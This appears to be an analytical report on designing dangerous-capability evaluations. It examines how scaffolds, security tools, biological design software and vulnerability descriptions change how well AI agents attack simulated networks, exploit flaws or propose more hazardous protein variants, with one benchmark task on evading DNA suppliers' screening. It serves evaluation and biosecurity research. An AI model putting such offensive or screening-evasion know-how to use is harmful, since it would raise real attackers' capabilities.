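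The published details of AISI's test at Zero Energy are more useful for this purpose. They include the security software, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs, and the median time and cost of a successful run. A reader can compare each of these with what a given attacker has.

### Turning an attacker into a test

Developers' descriptions of attackers leave many such settings unspecified. Zhang asks, for example, whether a test should count a model as successful if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred. The answer depends on the attacker's time and money, which a label such as "low-skilled" doesn't specify.

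Zhang's six attributes, each with four or five tiers, are meant to settle such questions. Some tiers are based on records of real attacks. In a study of forty jihadist plots in western Europe, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million.

One of Zhang's examples is a group of five criminals who want to make money quickly. The last column of the table below lists test conditions for this profile, which build on Zhang's suggestions and use the median price and duration of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs at Zero Energy.

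| Attribute | Lowest and highest tiers | The criminal group | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model; redefines what is possible | Builds workflows around models | A custom scaffold, but no fine-tuning |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; intuitive mastery | Knows concepts, can follow instructions | Help with the basics, none with the target |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster; an institution | A few people with an informal leader | Several sessions with shared notes |
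| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available; large permanent facilities | Its own servers and tools | Commercial attack software |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million | About 300 to 6,000 runs |
| Time horizon | Under a day; over six months | A day to a week | At most ten runs in a row |

Even at the bottom of its price range, the group could keep more than 25 copies of the model working at once for the whole week, well beyond AISI's dozen runs per model. But the group could not make hundreds of attempts on a real company without being noticed, so most of this computing would be useful only for rehearsal or for attacking many targets.

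Another of Zhang's profiles is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone in a shared university laboratory with less than $1,000 and several months to spare. A biology quiz would be a poor measure of how much a model helps this person, who already knows much of the material. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps trained biologists with planning. Both attackers might count as "moderately capable", but a test designed for one would provide little evidence about the other.

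The grading still requires judgement, and Zhang's example is not quite consistent. The text describes the criminals' skill with AI as "intermediate", but the profile places them one tier higher. They also rent their infrastructure, although their tier is meant for attackers who own and control it. Attackers in the lower technical tier run their own models but do not build workflows around them, so moving the criminals there would remove the custom scaffold from the test.

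Zhang wants developers to fix the profile before they test. They would publish it in their safety frameworks and explain in each system card how the tests matched all six attributes. An independent body would check this and keep a public register of profiles and results. Researchers in medicine and economics register their analysis plans in advance for a similar reason, to make selective reporting harder. A developer with an alarming result could no longer decide afterwards that no real attacker would have had the tools used in the test.

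Zhang argues that one format can suit organisations that worry about different attackers, because they can describe attackers in the same terms without having to agree about which ones matter. Readers can then see where the organisations disagree. Without a shared format, two companies may appear to measure the same risk while assuming very different attackers.

A fixed profile can also go out of date. If someone publishes a powerful scaffold for free, a person in the lowest technical tier may gain a tool that previously only the third tier could build. Zhang would let developers revise their profiles, with a new audit each time, but for an open-weight model the revision may come too late.

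## Experiments that add or remove security software

Zhang's criminal group would get a custom scaffold and commercial attack software in its test, while a less skilled group might get neither. How much this matters depends on how much the software helps a model that can already type commands. Several research teams have measured this by giving the same model different tools. Better tools made no difference in one simulated network, but across forty others they took a model from almost complete failure to almost complete success.

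### What security software does for a model

Companies usually distribute programs as binaries, the machine instructions that a processor runs. A decompiler makes a binary readable by turning it back into something close to source code. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, gave GPT-4 a decompiler only for tasks that involved binaries, because on other tasks it distracted the model, which would try to decompile scripts that it could already read.

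Other software lets the model test its guesses. A debugger can pause a running program and show its memory, and a Python interpreter does the exact arithmetic that language models often get wrong. If the model can try an input on the target and see what happens, it can correct an input that almost works.

Software can also track what the model has found, which helps because long attacks produce more text than a model can use well. In one simulated network that *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes, a model ran 108 commands, and one returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. A database outside the model can store the machines and passwords found so far and return only those needed for the next step.

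Finally, one reliable call can replace a series of commands that the model might get wrong. *KaliBench* (2026) reports that Kali Linux, the system AISI used at Zero Energy, offers more than 2,000 packages of security tools. A misspelt option can make a command fail, and command-line errors made up a quarter of GPT-4's failures in the tests by Shao and colleagues. An interface that rejects invalid settings can catch many of these errors before the command runs.

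### Letting a model check its guesses

Project Naptime, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%, relied heavily on this kind of checking. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the original benchmark was unrealistically hard. The benchmark showed the model a whole program and asked for a single input that would exploit it, without letting the model write out any reasoning. Naptime let the model reason over as many as 16 steps and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check of its final answer.

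They ran four models with the original prompt and with Naptime. These are the average scores on the buffer overflow tasks, out of 100, with partial credit:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 19 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 40 | 2 | 99 |
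| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 71 | 20 | 100 |

The stronger models gained far more from Naptime. A model had to request the right code, write a working script, run the target and report the result, and the weaker models could not reliably do all of this in one attempt. But some of their trouble came from the prompt, which didn't say that the task was to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 26 to as much as 72.

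A second set of tasks, on more advanced memory errors, shows how easily gains from other changes can be mistaken for gains from tools. After Glazunov and Brand had removed an unintended easy solution from these tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12 with the original setup. It scored 26 once they added a memory-error detector to the test environment, 32 with 20 attempts, and 55 with 20 attempts and Naptime. The first and last scores differ by 43 points, but Naptime accounts for only 23 of them, and part of that gain may come from letting the model reason. With a single attempt, two of the four models did slightly worse with Naptime than without it.

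Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, according to Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. But Hasnain's post of the same title quotes Big Sleep's developers, who thought a fuzzer written for the target would probably do at least as well. A fuzzer is a conventional program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. An attacker who already has a good fuzzer may gain little from adding a model, so a full ablation would test removing the model as well as removing the tools.

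### Better tools fix bad commands but not bad plans

The most direct ablation of security tools on a recent model dates from February 2026. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, studied agents that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They started GPT-5.2 with a plain command line and a simple rule for dropping old text, and then added three components, each on top of the last:

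| Configuration | XBOW: web tasks solved | PentestGPT benchmark: machines taken over | GOAD: machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command line | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| + tool layer | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| + planner | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

The tool layer connects the model to 38 security tools through interfaces that check the settings it gives them and tidy up their output. It also provides ready-made combinations of tools and retrieves documentation, known vulnerabilities and general attack guides. The 14-point gain on XBOW therefore reflects documents as well as software. The planner estimates the difficulty of each line of attack and drops the unpromising ones. The memory component stores findings, such as passwords, outside the model's context window.

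Most of XBOW's 104 tasks take one to three steps. A successful attack on GOAD, a simulated Windows network, usually requires chaining five to ten steps across several machines, and the tool layer alone did not help with that.

Deng and colleagues explain this result by dividing failures into two types. In a tooling failure (Type A), the agent has the right idea but lacks a tool or knowledge it needs, or gets a command wrong. In a planning failure (Type B), the agent has working tools but plans badly, for example by forgetting a password it found earlier or spending too long on a dead end. Two researchers classified 200 failed attempts by five older systems and attributed 42% to tooling and 58% to planning. Tooling accounted for 68% of the failures on XBOW, and planning for 79% of those on GOAD.

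To test the distinction between tooling failures and planning failures, researchers gave one older system the documentation and instructions it lacked. Its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, which supports the claim that better tooling can fix tooling failures. In another test, adding the planner's difficulty estimates cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27% but did not change the rate of tooling failures.

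The gain on XBOW is much larger than the variation between trials, which was 2 to 3 points. The gain of one machine on the PentestGPT benchmark could be chance, since results there varied by one machine either way. GOAD has only five machines, so a modest benefit from the tools might not show up.

Deng and colleagues added the tools before the planner, so their results do not show how well the planner would have worked without the tools. The two may be complementary, like the software and documents in the earlier invented example. The third GOAD machine was compromised only after the planner was added, and compromising it might have required both.

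### Software that takes over whole steps

Software can help a model attack a network of several machines, despite the GOAD results. Incalmo, a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, made a very large difference on such networks by taking over much more of the work. The model chooses from five broad tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching for information and copying data out. Conventional software then works out and runs the commands.

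Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five trials per network. Using Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one important target in 37 networks. The same model with a command line and a prompt written with a security expert reached one in only 3. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

The researchers also removed parts of the toolkit on ten of the networks and found that the five broad tasks mattered most. When they replaced those tasks with 19 smaller actions but kept the database of findings and a service that maps possible attack routes, none of the ten models they tried succeeded in any network. When they kept the broad tasks but removed the models' access to the database and the mapping service, models succeeded in one to five fewer networks.

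This fits the GOAD result fairly well. With nineteen working actions or 38 well-connected tools, the model still has to plan a long attack, whereas a broad task removes many of the decisions it could get wrong. The comparison is only suggestive because the two teams used different networks and models. But it shows that whether a failure counts as a tooling failure or a planning failure depends partly on how much the available software does.

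The small model Claude Haiku 3.5, using the Incalmo toolkit, copied every database in a simulation of the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax. The much stronger Sonnet 4 got a single file from that network without the toolkit. The score therefore measures the model and the toolkit together. In a follow-up on three networks, Singer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out the five tasks that conventional software otherwise handles, and it failed on all three. The planning model still contributes something, because Caldera, an older attack tool with more than 1,000 scripted actions and no language model, did not succeed in any of the ten networks where they tested it.

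Anthropic acknowledged that some of Incalmo's tools were built with the test scenarios in mind and that attacks on real networks would require new ones. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. A novice who downloaded Incalmo would probably do much worse than 37 out of 40 against real companies, but a state team could adapt the toolkit to its target.

### The same tools in different scaffolds

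Naptime and Incalmo changed the software and the scaffold together. To isolate the scaffold's effect, an experimenter has to keep the model and the software fixed. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, came close when they ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three scaffolds, all with the same debugger and binary-analysis programs installed. The agents had two hours to find an input that would crash a real open-source program.

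One of the scaffolds was EnIGMA, which gives a model special commands for searching files, starting a debugger and decompiling programs. Its creators, Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues, stated in the title of their 2025 paper that interactive tools "substantially assist" models in finding vulnerabilities, as cited in *Reveree* (2026). The others were Cybench, a research scaffold that runs any command the model writes in a Kali-style environment, and OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent that anyone can download.

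OpenCode, a general coding agent, solved all ten tasks for a total of $8.58. The security scaffolds EnIGMA and Cybench solved five each, for $21.06 and $49.34 respectively, although all three had access to the same analysis programs. Lu and Chen suspect that EnIGMA and Cybench delete older text too crudely, so the model has to study the same code again, but did not test this separately.

They also added further software to each scaffold. One program reports which parts of the target an input reaches, another suggests likely vulnerabilities, and a third maps how the code fits together. This is how many of the ten tasks each combination solved:

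| Scaffold | No addition | Coverage reports | Suggested vulnerabilities | Code map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cybench | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

OpenCode already had a perfect score without additions, and each addition raised its costs. The other scaffolds did worse with most of the additions. Lu and Chen ran each combination only once per task, so differences of one or two tasks may be due to chance. OpenCode's lead over the other two without additions is less likely to be due to chance, but ten tasks of one kind are too few to rank the scaffolds in general.

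### Whether newer models need less help

Claude Sonnet 3.5 could complete the Equifax simulation only with the Incalmo toolkit. With a command line and ordinary security tools, it searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without finding the target network. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 later completed the simulation in two of five trials using only ordinary tools. These were widely available open-source programs, not a custom toolkit, according to a passage quoted in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026). On that network, Sonnet 4.5 could do some of what Incalmo had done for Sonnet 3.5, such as recognising a known vulnerability and writing code to exploit it.

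The benefit of the specialised toolkit had shrunk on one of the nine networks in that comparison, but Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without it on five of them.

Deng and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend when they compared five existing penetration-testing systems. The systems solved between 27% and 39% of the XBOW tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. They emphasise that the relative difference between the best and worst systems halved, but the difference in percentage points fell only from 12 to 9. Their own tool layer still added 14 percentage points with the newer GPT-5.2.

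Combined with the Naptime results, this suggests that the benefit of a tool first rises and then falls as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to make much use of Naptime, while Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes do without Incalmo. A model that already solves nearly every task has little room to improve, so a small gain on an easy benchmark doesn't show that tools don't help on harder ones.

Models can also repair or replace some of their tools. Anthropic reported that in a simulation from summer 2025, a tool researchers had given Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes failed, and the model found another known way to do the same job. Models have since built their own tools at Zero Energy. If an evaluator withholds a tool, a model that can write it mainly needs more time and tokens, while a weaker model may lose the capability altogether.

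### Custom scaffolds and what attackers can download

A scaffold built by experts doesn't always outperform one that an ordinary attacker could download, so evaluators who use one can't assume their test errs on the side of caution. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an attacker using OpenCode could score twice as high as an evaluator using EnIGMA, at well under half the cost.

A plain command line can be competitive with specialized penetration-testing systems. GPT-5.2 solved 54% of the XBOW tasks with a plain command line, and 50% to 61% with the four systems that Deng and colleagues ran. Two of the four did worse than the command line. Deng and colleagues used each system's published code with its default settings, which is roughly what an attacker with little skill would do, whereas a more capable attacker could tune the system.

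Custom scaffolds can also be much better than the alternatives. The full system by Deng and colleagues reached 85% on XBOW with GPT-5.2, 24 points above the best of those four. Until they released the code, a test with their system would have overstated what an attacker could do with publicly available scaffolds. The same test would now be a fair estimate for anyone able to install the system. Incalmo's code is also public.

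An evaluator can cover these cases by testing the same model with a plain command line, the best free agent and a custom scaffold, and publishing all three scores. If the custom scaffold does much better than the free agent, its score applies mainly to attackers who can build something similar. If the free agent does as well or better, even a novice who can install it has the advantage the custom scaffold was meant to provide.

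## Experiments that add scientific software

The software that attacks a simulated network in a cyber test could also attack a real one. Scientific software usually produces only a design or a plan, and somebody still needs a laboratory, materials and skill to turn that into something physical. Most experiments with scientific software measure only the digital part, so a high score shows that an agent can do a specialist's computer work. Such an agent could supply what some attackers are missing, but not the laboratory, materials or practical skill that others need.

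### What the software does and what a language model adds

Scientific software relevant to biological and chemical misuse falls into five broad kinds:

- **Databases** hold known protein sequences, structures and chemical properties.
- **Predictors** estimate something that nobody has measured, such as a protein's shape (AlphaFold is the best-known example) or whether a molecule is toxic.
- **Biological design tools** are models that propose new sequences meant to have a desired property.
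- **Planning software** works out the steps for making a molecule.
- **Laboratory automation** carries out steps physically, for example with a robot that measures and mixes liquids.

The RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tools that predict or design. It excludes tools that only display or annotate existing biological material, because those tools do little to remove the main obstacles to making a new weapon. The report draws on an index of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019.

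These tools often lack a convenient interface, so users have to choose settings, format data and interpret error messages. A general language model can do this for someone who explains the goal in ordinary words. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes language models as interfaces between scientists, software, databases and laboratory equipment. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several tools at once, from planning an experiment to improving on its results.

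The tools have the same capabilities with or without a language model, so how much the model adds depends on the user. The model saves a computational biologist some time. The attacker Lee and colleagues consider has a life sciences background but has never used such tools, so the model might give them access to a whole class of software.

### ChemCrow and Coscientist

Two chemistry agents demonstrated the use of scientific software in 2023. One of them, *ChemCrow* (2023), gave GPT-4 18 tools, including literature search and programs for analysing molecules and reactions, and connected it to a robotic synthesis platform. The paper describes 14 use cases. The tools helped because the model lacked chemical knowledge. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) traces GPT models' difficulties with chemistry to this gap and judges that ChemCrow's tools substantially improved performance.

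The other agent, Coscientist, combined several language models that could search the web, read documentation and run code, as *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) explains. It designed and planned chemical experiments and carried them out with automated equipment.

ChemCrow and Coscientist both produced physical results, which many later tests do not attempt. But 14 use cases are too few to show how often an agent would fail. *ChemCrow* presents the agent as lowering the entry barrier for non-experts, but showing this would require comparing non-experts with and without it. A lone attacker in 2023 also did not have the same affordances. ChemCrow's builders had a robotic platform and added safety tools to the agent, while Coscientist's preprint, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), withheld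 the data, code and prompts because of safety concerns.

### The same models with and without tools

The most direct ablation of biological tools is *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 models to propose small changes to known proteins that would make them more hazardous. Each model answered without tools, then revised its proposals using evidence from six prediction and annotation tools, first in a single round and then in up to four.

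Nobody had to make the proteins, because other scientists had already measured the effects of 187,695 such changes. A score of 0 means a proposal was as hazardous as the average measured change, and each point is one standard deviation. The models averaged 0.359 without tools, 0.407 after one revision and 0.475 after the full set of rounds. The share of proposals in the most hazardous tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with 10% for random choices.

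Wang and colleagues describe this as a significant amplification of risk. The increase seems more modest, since the models already had most of their advantage over random choice without tools. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the tools, because the models that had them also had more chances to reconsider. The researchers ran a control with the same number of rounds and no tools, but its results were too noisy to serve as a reliable ablation. Naptime has the same ambiguity, since it gave models both a debugger and room to reason.

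Models with lower starting scores tended to gain more, with a correlation of −0.42 between starting score and gain. Wang and colleagues think the tools bring every model closer to a common ceiling. But chance would produce some of the same pattern, because a model that was unlucky in the first round has a low starting score and will probably improve afterwards even without the tools.

Adding an affordance can lower the chance of success in biology too. When the tools did not measure the property the task was about, some models relied on them anyway and replaced good proposals with worse ones.

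Wang and colleagues kept the models' reasoning effort low wherever the developer allowed it, to make the comparison fair. An attacker has no reason to do that, so the scores may understate what these models can do, with and without tools.

The scores are closer to physical results than those of most digital tests, because laboratory measurements covered about 84% of the proposals in the final condition and software estimated the rest. But each measurement concerns one change to one protein under laboratory conditions, so a high score does not show that a complete virus or toxin with that change would work, or that anyone could make it.

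### How agents compare with experts

SecureBio, an American biosecurity research organisation, has compared agents with human specialists in two benchmarks. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use biological AI models (BAIMs) to redesign a viral protein. It split the work into one planning task and eight practical steps. Eleven experts attempted three of the nine tasks, with one to four hours for each.

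*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) set three tasks related to obtaining and assembling DNA, on which its experts spent a total of 175 hours. In both studies, the agents had ten attempts at each task, the experts could not use AI, and scores run from 0 to 1 with partial credit. The model scores exclude refusals.

| Benchmark and task | Experts' average | Range of models' averages |
|---|---|---|
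| ABLE: plan the whole design project | 0.55 | 0.43 to 0.92 |
| ABLE: run the design software | 0.86 | 0.00 to 0.86 |
| ABLE: choose the best finished designs | 0.70 | 0.00 to 0.92 |
| ABC-Bench: design DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| ABC-Bench: get past DNA suppliers' checks | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| ABC-Bench: program a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The experts look much weaker in ABC-Bench, partly because it framed every task as a programming problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, and that several experts lost points through coding errors. Their score of 0.20 for programming the robot is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do the same job at a laboratory bench. In ABLE, where the task was to run the design software, the experts matched the best model.

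ABLE's results also depend on how much help the agents received. Cai and colleagues installed the software in advance, which takes time and expertise in practice. They also gave the agents the correct answers to earlier tasks, so a mistake on one task did not affect later ones. They suggest estimating success on the whole project by multiplying the success rates of the eight tasks. Only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on every task, and its rates multiply to 2.7%, or about one complete success in 37 attempts.

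That figure is rough and applies to an agent working alone. A knowledgeable person would do much better by checking each step and having the agent redo the bad ones, but a novice might not recognise a bad step.

In other respects, the benchmark may give false reassurance. Seven of the 15 models refused every task, so their scores don't measure what they could do without safeguards. Two open-weight models often stopped before using any tool, and excluding those runs raises their scores for running the design software from 0.48 and 0.29 to 0.96 and 0.97. An attacker who noticed that the agent had stopped could restart it. All the models date from 2025, although the paper appeared in September 2026.

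### Finding and running the software unaided

RAND's study tested an earlier stage, in which the agent has to find a suitable tool and work out how to operate it. Seven agents with web access answered questions about which tool to use. Many scored around 80% on questions about what a tool does, but scores fell to roughly 30% to 70% when the agent had to choose a tool for a described biological project. The two sets contained different questions, so the added context may not explain the whole drop.

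Lee and colleagues then gave the agents the code of two tools. The agents had to use one to reproduce predictions from a published paper and the other to redesign a protein. They mostly chose sensible approaches and often succeeded, but few succeeded every time. Many failures came from mishandling data, such as overlooking a gap in a structure file and producing a protein of the wrong length.

The study also varied how much biology the prompt contained, to imitate attackers with different amounts of knowledge. More detail helped agents with a harmless fluorescent protein but made them do worse with a viral protein, possibly because it distracted them from a database they needed. Refusals by the strongest models make the viral protein result harder to interpret. Even so, evaluators can't assume that writing an expert's knowledge into the prompt will reproduce what an expert would achieve with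 the agent.

An expert can also intervene later. One model often gave up on the protein redesign because its computer had no graphics processor, although it had been told in the instructions that the machine was adequate. Lee and colleagues expect that a short follow-up from a user would have fixed this. The test had no user, so its results understate what a person and the agent could do together.

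Developers' own reports contain less detail about biological tools. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for o1, in which a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time on a task involving AlphaFold. The other models, including o1, never succeeded. Lee and colleagues criticise such studies by developers for often omitting how the tests worked or covering too few models. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether o1 lacked the biological knowledge or could not operate the software. Anthropic and OpenAI have since used SecureBio's tasks in their model reports, which at least makes the task descriptions public.

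### From a design to a working result

Three of the fluorescent proteins that RAND's agents redesigned shared only 37% to 55% of their sequence with the original, yet software predicted that they would keep its characteristic barrel shape. This does not show that the designs work physically, because nobody made the proteins to see whether they would glow. Lee and colleagues scored whether the agent had operated the tool properly, which is reasonable to measure, but they did not test any design for function and warn against assuming that the proteins would work.

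SecureBio tested one ABC-Bench task in the laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of harmless DNA. It succeeded in all three attempts, and sequencing confirmed the results. A human assistant told the model where the materials were and relayed error messages when a program would not run. The model usually corrected an error after receiving the message once.

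The model did better with the real robot than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas with the robot the human assistant kept sending errors back to it until the program ran. A digital score can therefore be too low as well as too high. But three successes with a commercial kit and the supplier's instructions don't show that an agent could handle an unfamiliar procedure. A lone novice would also probably lack the assistant, the robot and the prepared materials.

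Agents have also contributed to designs that worked physically. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites 2025 work in which language-model agents built their own sequence of biological tools and designed functional nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. GovAI concludes that agents can "raise the floor" by letting less experienced researchers use such tools. The nanobodies are good evidence that agents can operate the tools well enough to produce something useful, but they don't show whether less experienced people could get the same result, since those people would also have to make and test the designs.

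### Whether software or laboratory work is the limit

Researchers who build agent benchmarks argue that question-and-answer tests miss the main way language models increase the risk. Lee and colleagues consider such tests generally poor guides to real-world risk because they measure what a model knows, not what it can do with that knowledge. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* makes the same distinction. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that models are making parts of expert judgement cheap and widely available across the whole workflow, including laboratory troubleshooting.

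The agent benchmarks support part of this case, since a quiz about proteins would not reveal that a model can run design software as well as a specialist. But quizzes can also overestimate a model. In ABLE, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B wrote the most complete plans of any model, scoring 0.92, but scored 0.00 at running the design software. An evaluator who had read only its plans would have greatly overestimated its ability.

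Others argue that physical work is still the limiting factor. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that agents are good at planning and at coordinating software and robots, but struggle with hands-on laboratory work, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also cautions that completing a research project on a computer does not automate experimental science. The laboratory trial that CSIS cites, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, supports this view. In that trial, 5.2% of novices with a language model completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

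The software itself can also be scarce. *Building Barricades* (2026) found that language models could produce plausible designs for a limited set of well-understood toxins. It lists a shortage of open-source design tools and of suitable training data among the current barriers, which it describes as ones the field could overcome within the coming decade. A test that supplies proprietary or specially built software would therefore overstate what an attacker can currently do with public tools.

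Much of this disagreement comes from considering different attackers. A state programme can employ people who already know the software, so an agent mostly saves it time. By the logic of CSIS's ladder, the largest gain probably goes to a group that has a laboratory and trained staff and lacks only a specialist in computational design. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* similarly describes the greatest concern as attackers who can combine agents with automated laboratories, especially well-funded non-state groups.

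ABLE offers limited evidence of how much such a group might gain. Experts who had used design tools before averaged 0.94 at running the software, and those who hadn't averaged 0.72. The best agent scored 0.86, so less experienced users who matched it would close more than half of that gap. But only four of the eleven experts lacked that experience, and nobody measured how they would have done with an agent's help.

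Cai and colleagues propose testing that directly by giving novices, general biologists and specialists the same tasks with and without a language model. Such a trial would also need a group in which an ordinary program runs the software, to separate the model's contribution from the tool's. Kim and Romero (2026), in *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design*, include both human baselines and baselines without language models for 76 protein design tasks. Making a sample of harmless designs in the laboratory would show whether better digital scores lead to more working proteins.

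## Experiments that add documents, search and knowledge of the target

A model with good software still has to know what to do with it. An evaluator might provide a textbook, the location of a flaw and the program's source code, or only the target's name. This information can affect the results more than the software does. In one 2024 experiment, removing a short public description of each flaw cut GPT-4's success rate from 87% to 7%.

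### Three kinds of information

| Kind | Examples | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| General references | Manuals, attack guides, accounts of how people solved past security exercises | Almost anyone, usually free |
| Description of the weakness | An entry in a public database, a crash report, the patch that fixes the flaw | Anyone after publication; before that, only those who find, buy or steal it |
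| Knowledge of the target | Software versions, network maps, staff names, passwords, private source code | Outsiders can discover some of it; the rest takes an insider, a thief or a spy, and some attackers never get it |

Security researchers distinguish flaws by how much attackers know about them. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developer doesn't yet know about, while a one-day is already public but some users haven't patched it. Attackers can also learn about a one-day from its patch, by comparing the old code with the new.

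A public description of a flaw is useful only to an attacker who knows that the target has that flaw. A test that provides both the description and a vulnerable system therefore also provides some knowledge of the target.

### With and without the public description

The 87% and 7% figures come from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which used 15 real flaws, nearly all from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database. The agent had a terminal, a browser and web search. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts when it had the CVE descriptions, and only one without them.

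Fang and colleagues conclude that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But the description must have done more than identify the flaw. GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases without a description, and it would have exploited about four of those five if it had then done as well as it did with one. The descriptions may also have contained details that the exploits required, or the search may have filled much of the model's context window. With only 15 flaws, chance could also explain part of the difference.

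*Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) objects that this research group always gave its agents the CVE entry, a list of possible exploits or step-by-step instructions, and so tested mainly the exploitation stage. The objection applies to the 87% figure, but in the experiment without descriptions the agent had to find the flaw.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gain from a description. It tested three GPT-4o agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications, with five attempts at each. The paper's results give a best success rate of 13% without descriptions and 25% with them, but its introduction gives 13% as the best rate with descriptions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

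One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions. According to its logs, it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one in the CVE entry. In a payroll program, for example, it got in through the login form, while the entry described a flaw on another page. A description can therefore make a model less likely to succeed by directing it to a harder flaw.

These success rates are too old to show what current models can do without a description. GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy when given only the objective.

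### Graded levels of information

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built a much larger benchmark with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model has to write an input that triggers the flaw, usually by making the program crash. The benchmark has four levels of information, and each adds to the one before:

| Level | What the model receives | Attacker it resembles |
|---|---|---|
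| 0 | The vulnerable source code | Someone looking for unknown flaws |
| 1 | A text description of the flaw | Someone who has read a public report |
| 2 | A record of where the program crashed | Someone with a more complete report |
| 3 | The patch and the repaired code | Someone attacking users who have not yet updated |

The main results come from level 1. Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 17.9% of the flaws without extended reasoning. GPT-5 triggered 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. These models date from 2025 or earlier. For comparison, human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

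The level 1 descriptions are probably better than what many attackers would have. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them from the developers' notes on each patch, and excluded flaws whose notes had too little information about the location and cause. Real reports are often vaguer, and an attacker has to work from a vague report if it describes the target's only flaw.

Tests at level 0 may also be too strict because benchmarks usually give credit only for finding the flaw on record, while an attacker can use any flaw that works. When Wang and colleagues let agents search 431 open-source projects freely, the agents found 25 previously unknown flaws.

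*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from an overlapping team, suggests that finding and triggering flaws is still harder for agents than repairing them. It compared agents that had to find, trigger and repair a flaw with agents that only had to repair it, given a working trigger and its crash logs. Across 920 flaws, agents were good at writing repairs, but their difficulty with the earlier steps lowered their success on the whole task. Repair is a defender's job, but attackers also have to find and trigger flaws, so a leaked trigger would save them the steps that are hardest for models. BountyBench also covers finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, but it includes only 40 because its creators prepared every task by hand.

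### What general references add

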